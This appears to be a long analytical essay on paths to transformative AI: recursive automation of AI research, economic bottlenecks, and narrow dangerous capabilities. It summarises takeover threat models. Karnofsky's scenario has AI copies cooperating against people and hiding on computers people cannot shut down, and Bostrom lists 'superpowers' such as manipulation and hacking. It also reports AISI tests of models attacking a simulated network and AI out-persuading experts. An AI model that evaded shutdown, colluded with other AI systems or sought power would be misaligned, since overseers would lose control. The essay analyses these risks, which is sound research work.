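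The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the obstacles. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, even the economists who expected modest growth agreed that AI could add most to GDP through research and development.

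## Whether automating AI research alone would be enough

If AI could add most to the economy through research, a system that could do little besides research might not need broad abilities at first, because it could help invent the ones it lacked.

### Research in place of breadth

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. It could be a collection of specialised systems, where some write papers or criticise designs and others manage the work. Because PASTA systems could find cheaper ways to make more of themselves, research would no longer depend on the slowly growing number of people. Karnofsky thinks this could cause explosive progress even if the systems were only as good as human scientists.

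However, PASTA may not be much narrower than AGI. The activities behind technological progress include handling tissue samples and running clinical trials, and a system that could do all of them could probably do many other jobs too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, requires less in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that automating AI research alone would be enough. AI researchers read papers, propose ideas, test them on computers and interpret the results, so AI could do their job without robots or a laboratory. He describes a loop with three steps:

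1. AI systems do the research that people at AI companies do now.
2. They find better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing power.
3. The same chips can then run more and better AI researchers, who find the next improvements sooner.

Aschenbrenner estimated that AI companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading company. He thought these automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, making AI about 100,000 times more efficient. He expected the resulting systems to learn to do the rest of cognitive work, solve robotics and speed up the other sciences. If he is right, AI wouldn't need a wide range of abilities to start this process, because it would gain them along the way.

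### When the loop accelerates

More AI researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Let E be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a chip can do. Let C be all the research done so far, and let r be the number of times E doubles when C doubles. Then

E ∝ C^r

To double E, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But AI also does the research twice as fast, because efficiency has doubled and the number of chips is fixed. Therefore

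time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

This ratio is below 1 only if r is above 1, so progress accelerates only if each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of efficiency. The equivalent condition for the whole economy was easier to meet, because output could also buy more machines.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 1.2 from computer vision research and 0.83 from computer chess research. The table shows what each estimate would imply if AI did all the research and the first doubling took a year.

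| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one | 89% | 115% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 4 months | 43 months |
| Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) | 6.3 years | 20.6 years |

If the value were exactly 1, ten doublings would take ten years. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below 1. An estimate for language models is higher, at 1.89.

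Aschenbrenner roughly estimates r at 2, because algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. He adds that progress could be dramatic even if r is below the threshold, because going from hundreds of researchers to millions would speed it up enormously at the start. In the chess case, if that initial speedup cut the first doubling from a year to a month, AI would still become 1,000 times more efficient in less than two years. The value of r determines whether progress keeps speeding up, but the initial speedup may matter more over the first few years.

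### Cheaper AI labour and fewer human-only tasks

This calculation assumes that AI can do all the research and that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, rejects the second assumption because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

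His model divides AI progress into efficiency, which is the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, as in the weak-link models of the economy.

If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and is available without limit. Compared with people working alone, research can then increase by at most a factor of

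(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10 times when σ is 0 and about 370 times when σ is 0.61, the value that Tadepalli uses. The exponent is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula for the economy because the researchers whom AI replaces all move to the remaining human tasks.

If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 1,000 could never do more research than 2,000 people, however many tasks its AI learned. Sustained acceleration therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

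efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year. He measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which doubles about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

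No one has published a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45.

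These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The estimates he uses for this rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

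The capability estimate also depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, though an hour spent choosing a research direction could be harder to automate than a week of programming. The other is that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, which contain 96 tasks with measured completion times.

### Computing power for experiments

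Tadepalli counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments. AI companies test many ideas by training models, so a million extra researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power the most important obstacle. He reports an argument by his friend James Bradbury that tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute little to the most advanced AI because they lack computing power, while perhaps a thousand people inside companies do most of the work. Aschenbrenner replies that many of the academics worked on other kinds of AI, and that they don't know what the companies have already learned.

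He already allows for a severe shortage, since he expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold. AI researchers could check their code for errors before running it, test more ideas on small models and skip experiments whose results they could predict. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding mistakes and low-value experiments would save most projects between two thirds and nine tenths of their computing power. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power that later experiments need.

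Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more doubtful in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They observe that, among the kinds of software they studied, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each about three- to fourfold a year. If researchers and experiments are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7, the acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

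If experiments matter this much, the estimates of r are probably too high, because some of the progress attributed to researchers came from extra chips. Suppose staff and computing power for experiments contribute equally, and the computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 1.81 doublings. Total research effort then doubles about 1.52 times a year, and Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns falls from 1.07 to 0.87. That figure assumes that as software becomes more efficient, experiments need proportionally less computing power. If they don't, perhaps because the important tests always require the largest models, the returns are only about 0.44. The language-model estimate of 1.89 leaves more room for such a correction, but the need for experiments could easily determine whether progress accelerates.

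### Research judgement and other bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies the weak-link argument to research in general. He models a laboratory that divides its budget between people and machines. If the machines become 1% more productive at their existing tasks, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of the budget. When machines account for 20% of spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up research by only about 2%. Their share of the budget also falls as they improve, so each further gain in intelligence speeds up research by less.

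His model has the same upper limit as Tadepalli's. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at half the tasks, research becomes at most four times as fast as if people did everything.

This objection is stronger against PASTA than against Aschenbrenner's narrower claim. Oettl (2026) writes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that testing drugs and computer chips is a physical process, but almost every stage of software development is digital. AI can therefore repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory.

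Research judgement could still be a bottleneck in software. Oettl describes AI as a tool for people who exercise judgement and notes that current systems couldn't derive general relativity on their own. This limit may not be permanent. Aschenbrenner mentions an intern at an AI company whose supervisor could often predict the results of experiments the intern suggested. The supervisor had learned this from years of trying things, and AI could learn from millions of experiments. That seems plausible for predicting whether a small change will improve a model, but less so for choosing a line of research that takes years to produce results, because AI would have far fewer examples to learn from.

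Adding researchers may also lead to more duplicated work. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the blog Interconnects, expects that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and that progress will stay closer to a straight line. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites some related evidence from other sciences. In a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The narrowing is small, and adopters may have been more productive to begin with. But the study shows why the number of papers or experiments is a poor measure of progress.

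Aschenbrenner accepts that the last few tasks could be hard to automate. He expects progress to be about three times as fast once AI can do more than 90% of AI research, and at least ten times as fast once it can do all of it. He thinks the remaining tasks would delay full automation by a couple of years. By then, AI's abilities would be uneven, and far above human level in areas such as programming.

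### Whether research creates most of the value

Erdil and Barnett also argue that most of AI's economic effect will come from outside research. They estimate that formal research and development (R&D) accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American output per hour worked since 1988, while investment in machines, buildings and other capital accounts for about half. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth much more than automating research.

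They add that doing a researcher's whole job requires a wide range of abilities. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform required abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, operating laboratory equipment and directing long studies. They expect that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have automated much of the ordinary workforce.

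This makes it less likely that a PASTA would arrive before broadly capable AI. It applies less to AI that only does AI research, which involves no tissue samples or toxic materials. Such AI would still need to complete long projects and coordinate with others, but those abilities fall far short of covering nearly all cognitive domains.

The argument about economic value doesn't show that research automation would be insufficient either, because research automation could be enough to transform the world even if broad automation were worth more. Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology that automated all R&D but nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Added to the usual 2%, that would be at the edge of what Karnofsky means by "transformative".

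R&D contributed little in the past partly because research effort grew slowly. They calculate that if all productivity growth came from research, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in spending would eventually make the economy about four times as large. AI might not deliver that much, since the spending includes laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. But a small effect per unit of research can add up to a large one if research grows enormously.

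AI might need only limited abilities outside software research for growth to accelerate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In their simulation, which they call simple, output becomes infinite within six years because discoveries in one field help the others and higher output pays for more research.

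### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI in research. Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. As Tadepalli points out, Anthropic published only totals, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so nobody outside the company can check the figures.

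OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Its agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

*RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing" but also many sincere beliefs in an earlier Anthropic account of its productivity gains.

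Even accurate figures of this kind wouldn't show whether the loop can accelerate, because they measure how much work AI does, and the condition for acceleration depends on how much progress that work produces. If Claude did 26% of the tasks alone and infinitely fast, Anthropic's research could become at most 1.8 times as fast with a σ of 0.5. The share's rise from less than 1% in six months is more striking than its level, but such a rise can slow once AI has taken over the easiest work.

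Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they fit the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it.

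Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists tried to measure the whole loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and of computing power for training or experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as "very loose". AI already helps to build its successors, so the loop exists, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to accelerate without more chips or people.

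### From better AI to a changed world

If the loop did accelerate, it would first produce better AI software. That software would have to work well in other fields to change much outside the laboratory, and better learning methods would still need data. Language models were trained on text from the internet, but Aschenbrenner acknowledges that no similar collection exists for robot movements. He expects AI researchers to make up for this with simulations and artificial data.

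The system would also need factories and equipment. Aschenbrenner expects AI to direct human workers until robots can replace them. He thinks testing robots in the physical world and building the first ones might take a few years, but no longer. That seems optimistic if the new factories need equipment that takes years to make.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that new ideas would also face barriers to implementation. A system that persuaded investors and regulators to cooperate would need social abilities that AI research may not require. Even if they cooperated, some procedures would take a fixed amount of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15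 days' public notice.

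## Narrow capabilities that could cause catastrophe or shift power

AI with abilities too narrow to make an economy much richer might still be able to damage it badly, or give whoever controls the AI power over everyone else, because causing harm can require less cooperation than producing benefits. A new drug helps nobody until researchers have tested it, a regulator has approved it and a factory has made it, but someone who attacks the factory's computers doesn't need any of these people to cooperate.

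### Why harm can need fewer abilities

Jones bases this conclusion on the same weak links that he expects to slow growth. In a June podcast from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he compared the economy to a chain with twenty links. He writes in his slides that making 17 of the links infinitely strong may have only modest effects, but breaking any one link makes the whole chain useless.

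In the weak-link formula, losing most of one link could lower output far more than an unlimited supply of it would raise output. Suppose each of the twenty links accounts for 5% of spending and σ is 0.3. An unlimited supply of one link would raise output by about 2%. Halving its supply would lower output by about 8%, and cutting it by 90% would lower output by about 65%.

Jones used to find weak links reassuring because he thought that if they delayed AI's economic effects by 20 or 30 years, they would also delay AI that could build a dangerous virus. He told Stanford GSB that he is now probably more worried than he was a year ago, because an AI system that could hack as well as the best human could do enormous harm without automating anything else. He also worries about how many people could access such a system. The world has survived nuclear weapons partly because so few parties have them,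 and he suspects someone would use one if all eight billion people had them.

A study summarised in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) found that the price of a given level of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open-source models, which people can run without a company's supervision, cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

However, the calculation for the twenty links assumes that nobody can replace what the economy loses. A real economy has many power stations, banks and ports. When one fails, others can often take over part of its work. Jones gives the example of an attacker who sets every balance at a bank to zero. This would be disastrous while it lasted, but a bank with good backups could restore the balances. Other losses would probably shrink as people adapted.

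An attack is also a chain of steps. If it has ten essential steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only 11% of the time. An AI system that did one of those steps perfectly would raise this to 13%. But if the attackers could do only nine of the steps, a system that did the tenth perfectly would raise their chance of success from zero to 13%. A narrow ability is therefore most dangerous when its users already have everything else they need. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

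Defenders can use AI too. A system that is superhuman at finding flaws in software can find them for the software's owner, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. But the repair has to reach every customer, while an attacker needs only one who hasn't installed it. In biology the defender's position is worse, because people can't become immune overnight. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends on the type of attack and on who gets the system first.

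The risk also depends on how much people spend on defence. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head. For a risk spread over two decades, this would justify spending 5% of GDP a year. He acknowledges that the calculation ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk. AI companies have too little incentive to spend that much, because other people would bear most of the harm.

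Even if defenders failed, a disaster as large as the Black Death would fall far short of the industrial revolution on Muehlhauser's chart. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain much more than how a disaster would start. People live in many different places and conditions, so the harm would have to spread, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the others, and blocking an essential step stops that path to extinction, though other paths may remain.

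They distinguish between extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all real influence over the future. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people handed over more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. Jones's asymmetry is therefore a good reason to expect serious harm before large benefits, but it is much weaker evidence that a narrow system could change the world permanently.

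### Which abilities would give a system decisive power

Several authors have tried to identify the abilities an AI system would need to take power from humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises six "superpowers" and their uses:

- Intelligence amplification, for making itself more capable.
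- Strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for winning support and influencing what people do.
- Hacking, for obtaining computers and money.
- Technology research, for creating weapons and means of surveillance.
- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

A system has one of these superpowers only if it is far better at the skill than the people and systems around it. If five rival companies had equally good hacking systems, none of the systems would have the hacking superpower, even if all five were better than any human hacker.

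Bostrom thinks that a system strong in one area could acquire other abilities, for example by using its skill in AI research to improve its social skills. In the discussion of the chapter, one participant argues that intelligence amplification matters most but that other superpowers could replace it. A very persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and a rich one could pay them to. It may therefore be easier to substitute one route to power for another than to substitute one economic task for another. This is a good reason to think that a system could start with narrow abilities, although a rich system could buy only what people were willing to sell.

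In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) describes a system with three properties rather than requiring any particular skill. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the models the system uses to plan represent fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives his examples of tasks that confer power: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. It also lists a precondition for strategic awareness, that the system knows it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use.

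In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI might not need any superhuman skill to defeat humanity. Developing a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of both, he calculates that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

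| | Level of ability | Breadth of ability | Why the system would seek power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Far above everyone else | One superpower might lead to the others | Assumed for the purpose of the list |
| Carlsmith | Above the best humans | Some tasks that give power, plus planning and strategic awareness | Argued for separately |
| Karnofsky | About human | Nearly everything a remote worker can do | Assumed, along with cooperation between copies |

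Bostrom leaves out manual skill, because a system with money or influence could get people or machines to do physical work. He also leaves out abilities that matter only when people misuse AI, because he is asking what a system would need to take control for itself. Carlsmith doesn't say which skills would be enough. He needs only the premise that some set of skills would give a system power. He then argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems and that it will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways.

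Planning and strategic awareness are essential to Carlsmith's argument because the danger he describes comes from the system's own pursuit of power. A terrorist or a dictator who used AI could do the planning himself. Dangerous misuse may therefore require less capable AI than a takeover by AI would.

Karnofsky thinks AI could transform the world without surpassing people if there were enough copies of it. But his scenario still requires great breadth, since each copy can do more or less any intellectual task that a person can. The scenario is a good argument that near-universal superiority is unnecessary, but it doesn't support the claim that a narrow system would be enough.

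Karnofsky's numbers depend on how much computing power each copy needs. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects the computers used for training to run only millions of copies, but fast enough that a million could do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on such huge numbers. That seems right if the copies are skilled enough, since a few thousand excellent programmers may be more useful in a cyberattack than millions of average ones.

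Karnofsky thinks people would probably struggle to stop the systems by switching off servers, because so many capable systems would probably find computers that people couldn't easily shut down, perhaps with the help of human allies. He doesn't expect AI in other companies and countries to counter these systems if all of them cooperate against people. He compares any warning signs to those before a revolution, when most rebels wait to act until they can win together.

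These replies depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems would cooperate. Copies of one model might cooperate easily because they have the same goals, but systems from rival companies might not, and some could help people find the others. A system with the goal of getting rid of all people would also have to maintain its power supply and chip factories without them, or these would eventually fail.

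### Evidence for single capabilities

The evidence for dangerous abilities in current systems is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged about ten with the same amount of computation and about 16 with ten times as much. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

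A long attack requires high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete the attack 3% of the time. With a 96% chance at each step, it would succeed 27% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 72% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn a system that almost never completes an attack into one that usually does. Real steps vary in difficulty, but for the same reason, average progress through the network can be a poor guide to when complete attacks will begin to succeed.

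No one was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can attack a small, poorly defended network without human help. It is weaker evidence for Jones's claim that Mythos can already hack as well as the best human, and it doesn't measure how much lasting damage an attack on a bank or an electricity grid would do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's persuasiveness directly with that of experts in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them to support it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far human persuaders moved these ratings, compared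 with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Of the people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

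AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI's replies to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is hardly reassuring about online politics, where nobody imposes such limits, but it doesn't suggest that AI has a deep understanding of human psychology that people lack.

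AI could also get people to act. It was more than three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

Such an ability could decide a close election, and a campaign with much better AI than its opponent might gain a large advantage. The experiments are much weaker evidence of Bostrom's social manipulation superpower. The participants had agreed to take part, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and gave their second rating immediately afterwards. A minister or company director with advisers and good reasons to be suspicious would be much harder to manipulate. Each participant also faced only one persuader, whereas in a real campaign the other side could use AI too.

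The evidence for biology is much less alarming, but it is also older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models available in mid-2025. They attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference of about one person that was not statistically significant.

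So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant either. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

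Novices need practical skill as well as knowledge to do laboratory work, which supports the view that attacks, too, can fail at a single weak step. The trial provides little evidence about how much today's stronger models would help novices, or how much any model would help a trained biologist who lacks only one piece of knowledge. AI could supply that missing piece even if it helped a beginner very little.

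### Changes in how people learn and make decisions

AI might also change the world without causing a catastrophe or much faster growth. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that people focus too much on the most dramatic possibilities and too little on which changes will come first. Early changes affect who has power and what tools people have when later ones arrive.

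The essay describes three possible paths, including a "silent intelligence explosion" and a "turbocharged economy". In the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. In the second, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks across the economy. Many people lose their jobs, research speeds up but still needs humans, and society gets used to capable AI before the intelligence explosion begins.

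On the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background of platforms people already use and increasingly determines what they see and trust. This could make forecasts of political events as ordinary as weather forecasts and help large groups reach agreements that are impossible now, but it could also mislead millions of people at once.

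Forethought tentatively expects changes of this last kind before anything like a superintelligent agent. Today's systems already seem close to what those changes would require, and technologies rarely improve in one sudden jump. Adoption could also be quick, because people can ask a chatbot about politics without anyone building new factories or robots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

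The argument is weakest on the size of the effect. Forethought thinks these tools might at first resemble social media, which changed how people interact without much changing who holds power, and might only later matter as much as literacy, computers or liberal democracy. Computers alone would fit the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme, but the essay doesn't explain what would take AI tools from the first stage to the second. Forethought is more confident that the order of events matters than about what the order will be.

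They also think people could change the order. If governments and companies invested early in AI that helps people reason and cooperate, they might be better prepared for more dangerous systems. However, the same investment could help whoever controls the tools. An AI system that millions of people relied on for news would give its owner great influence, even if it couldn't write software or design a drug.

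### Many specialised services instead of one general system

All three of Forethought's paths could eventually lead to a system with very broad abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could transform society without any such system. In his alternative, "comprehensive AI services", each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and stops when it is finished. People and companies combine the services as needed.

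AI development is also a set of such jobs. One service might design a new model, another train it and a third test it. As these services improve, they make other services easier to build, so AI can speed up its own development even though no single system rewrites itself. The development services can produce new abilities whenever someone needs them. Drexler defines general intelligence as this capacity to keep producing new services, rather than as a single system that can already do everything.

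He argues that people could get the benefits of a general agent without building one, though he doesn't claim that building one would be impossible. He thinks many services with limited tasks would be easier to control than an agent with its own goals.

Two developments have weakened this as a forecast. AI companies have found that one large model can translate, program and answer legal questions, so they have little reason to build a separate system for each task. They also sell agents that carry out long tasks, because customers would rather delegate a whole project than connect a dozen services themselves. Connecting the services is difficult cognitive work. If people had to do it, they could limit how well the whole system performed, and a service that did it well for every kind of project would need much of the breadth that Drexler wanted to avoid.

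Neither development shows that a collection of services would be insufficient. If cheap services together did nearly all cognitive work, employers would have no economic reason to care whether one system or a thousand did it. But together, those services would then surpass people in nearly all cognitive domains. Drexler gives good reasons to think that no single system needs such breadth, but AI as a whole would need it to replace most cognitive workers.

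AI services could shift power without being able to plan or do research. A government could combine translation, face recognition and search to watch everyone in the country, a job that would once have taken millions of informers, and could supply the goals itself. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that systems far short of general superiority can be hard to control once people use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions.

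## Which mental abilities such a system needs, and how they are measured

AI would need a wide range of abilities to replace most cognitive workers, but testing it on everything people do for pay would take far too long. Psychologists can't test people on every task either, so they test abilities that many tasks share, such as memory and reasoning, and use the results to predict how someone will do on other tasks. If this also worked for AI, a few dozen tests could show how close a system was to surpassing people in nearly all cognitive domains and which abilities it still lacked.

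### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. When people who do well on one test also tend to do well on certain others, psychologists take this as evidence that those tests draw on a shared ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a short list of words, at the bottom.

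Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains and gave each of them 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
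| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple arithmetic quickly | 3 | 3 |
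| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores were uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think the inability to store new memories is perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

The scores stop at the level of a proficient adult. A system that solved problems no mathematician had solved would get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that could only answer the exam questions. A total of 100 would therefore show that AI had matched a very capable all-rounder, but not that it had surpassed the best people in every field. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that runs cyber campaigns against power grids and AI that does all AI research by itself.

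The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still relied on the published scores.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

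They propose measuring a system in three stages:

1. Test it on many private tasks, including some that isolate each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

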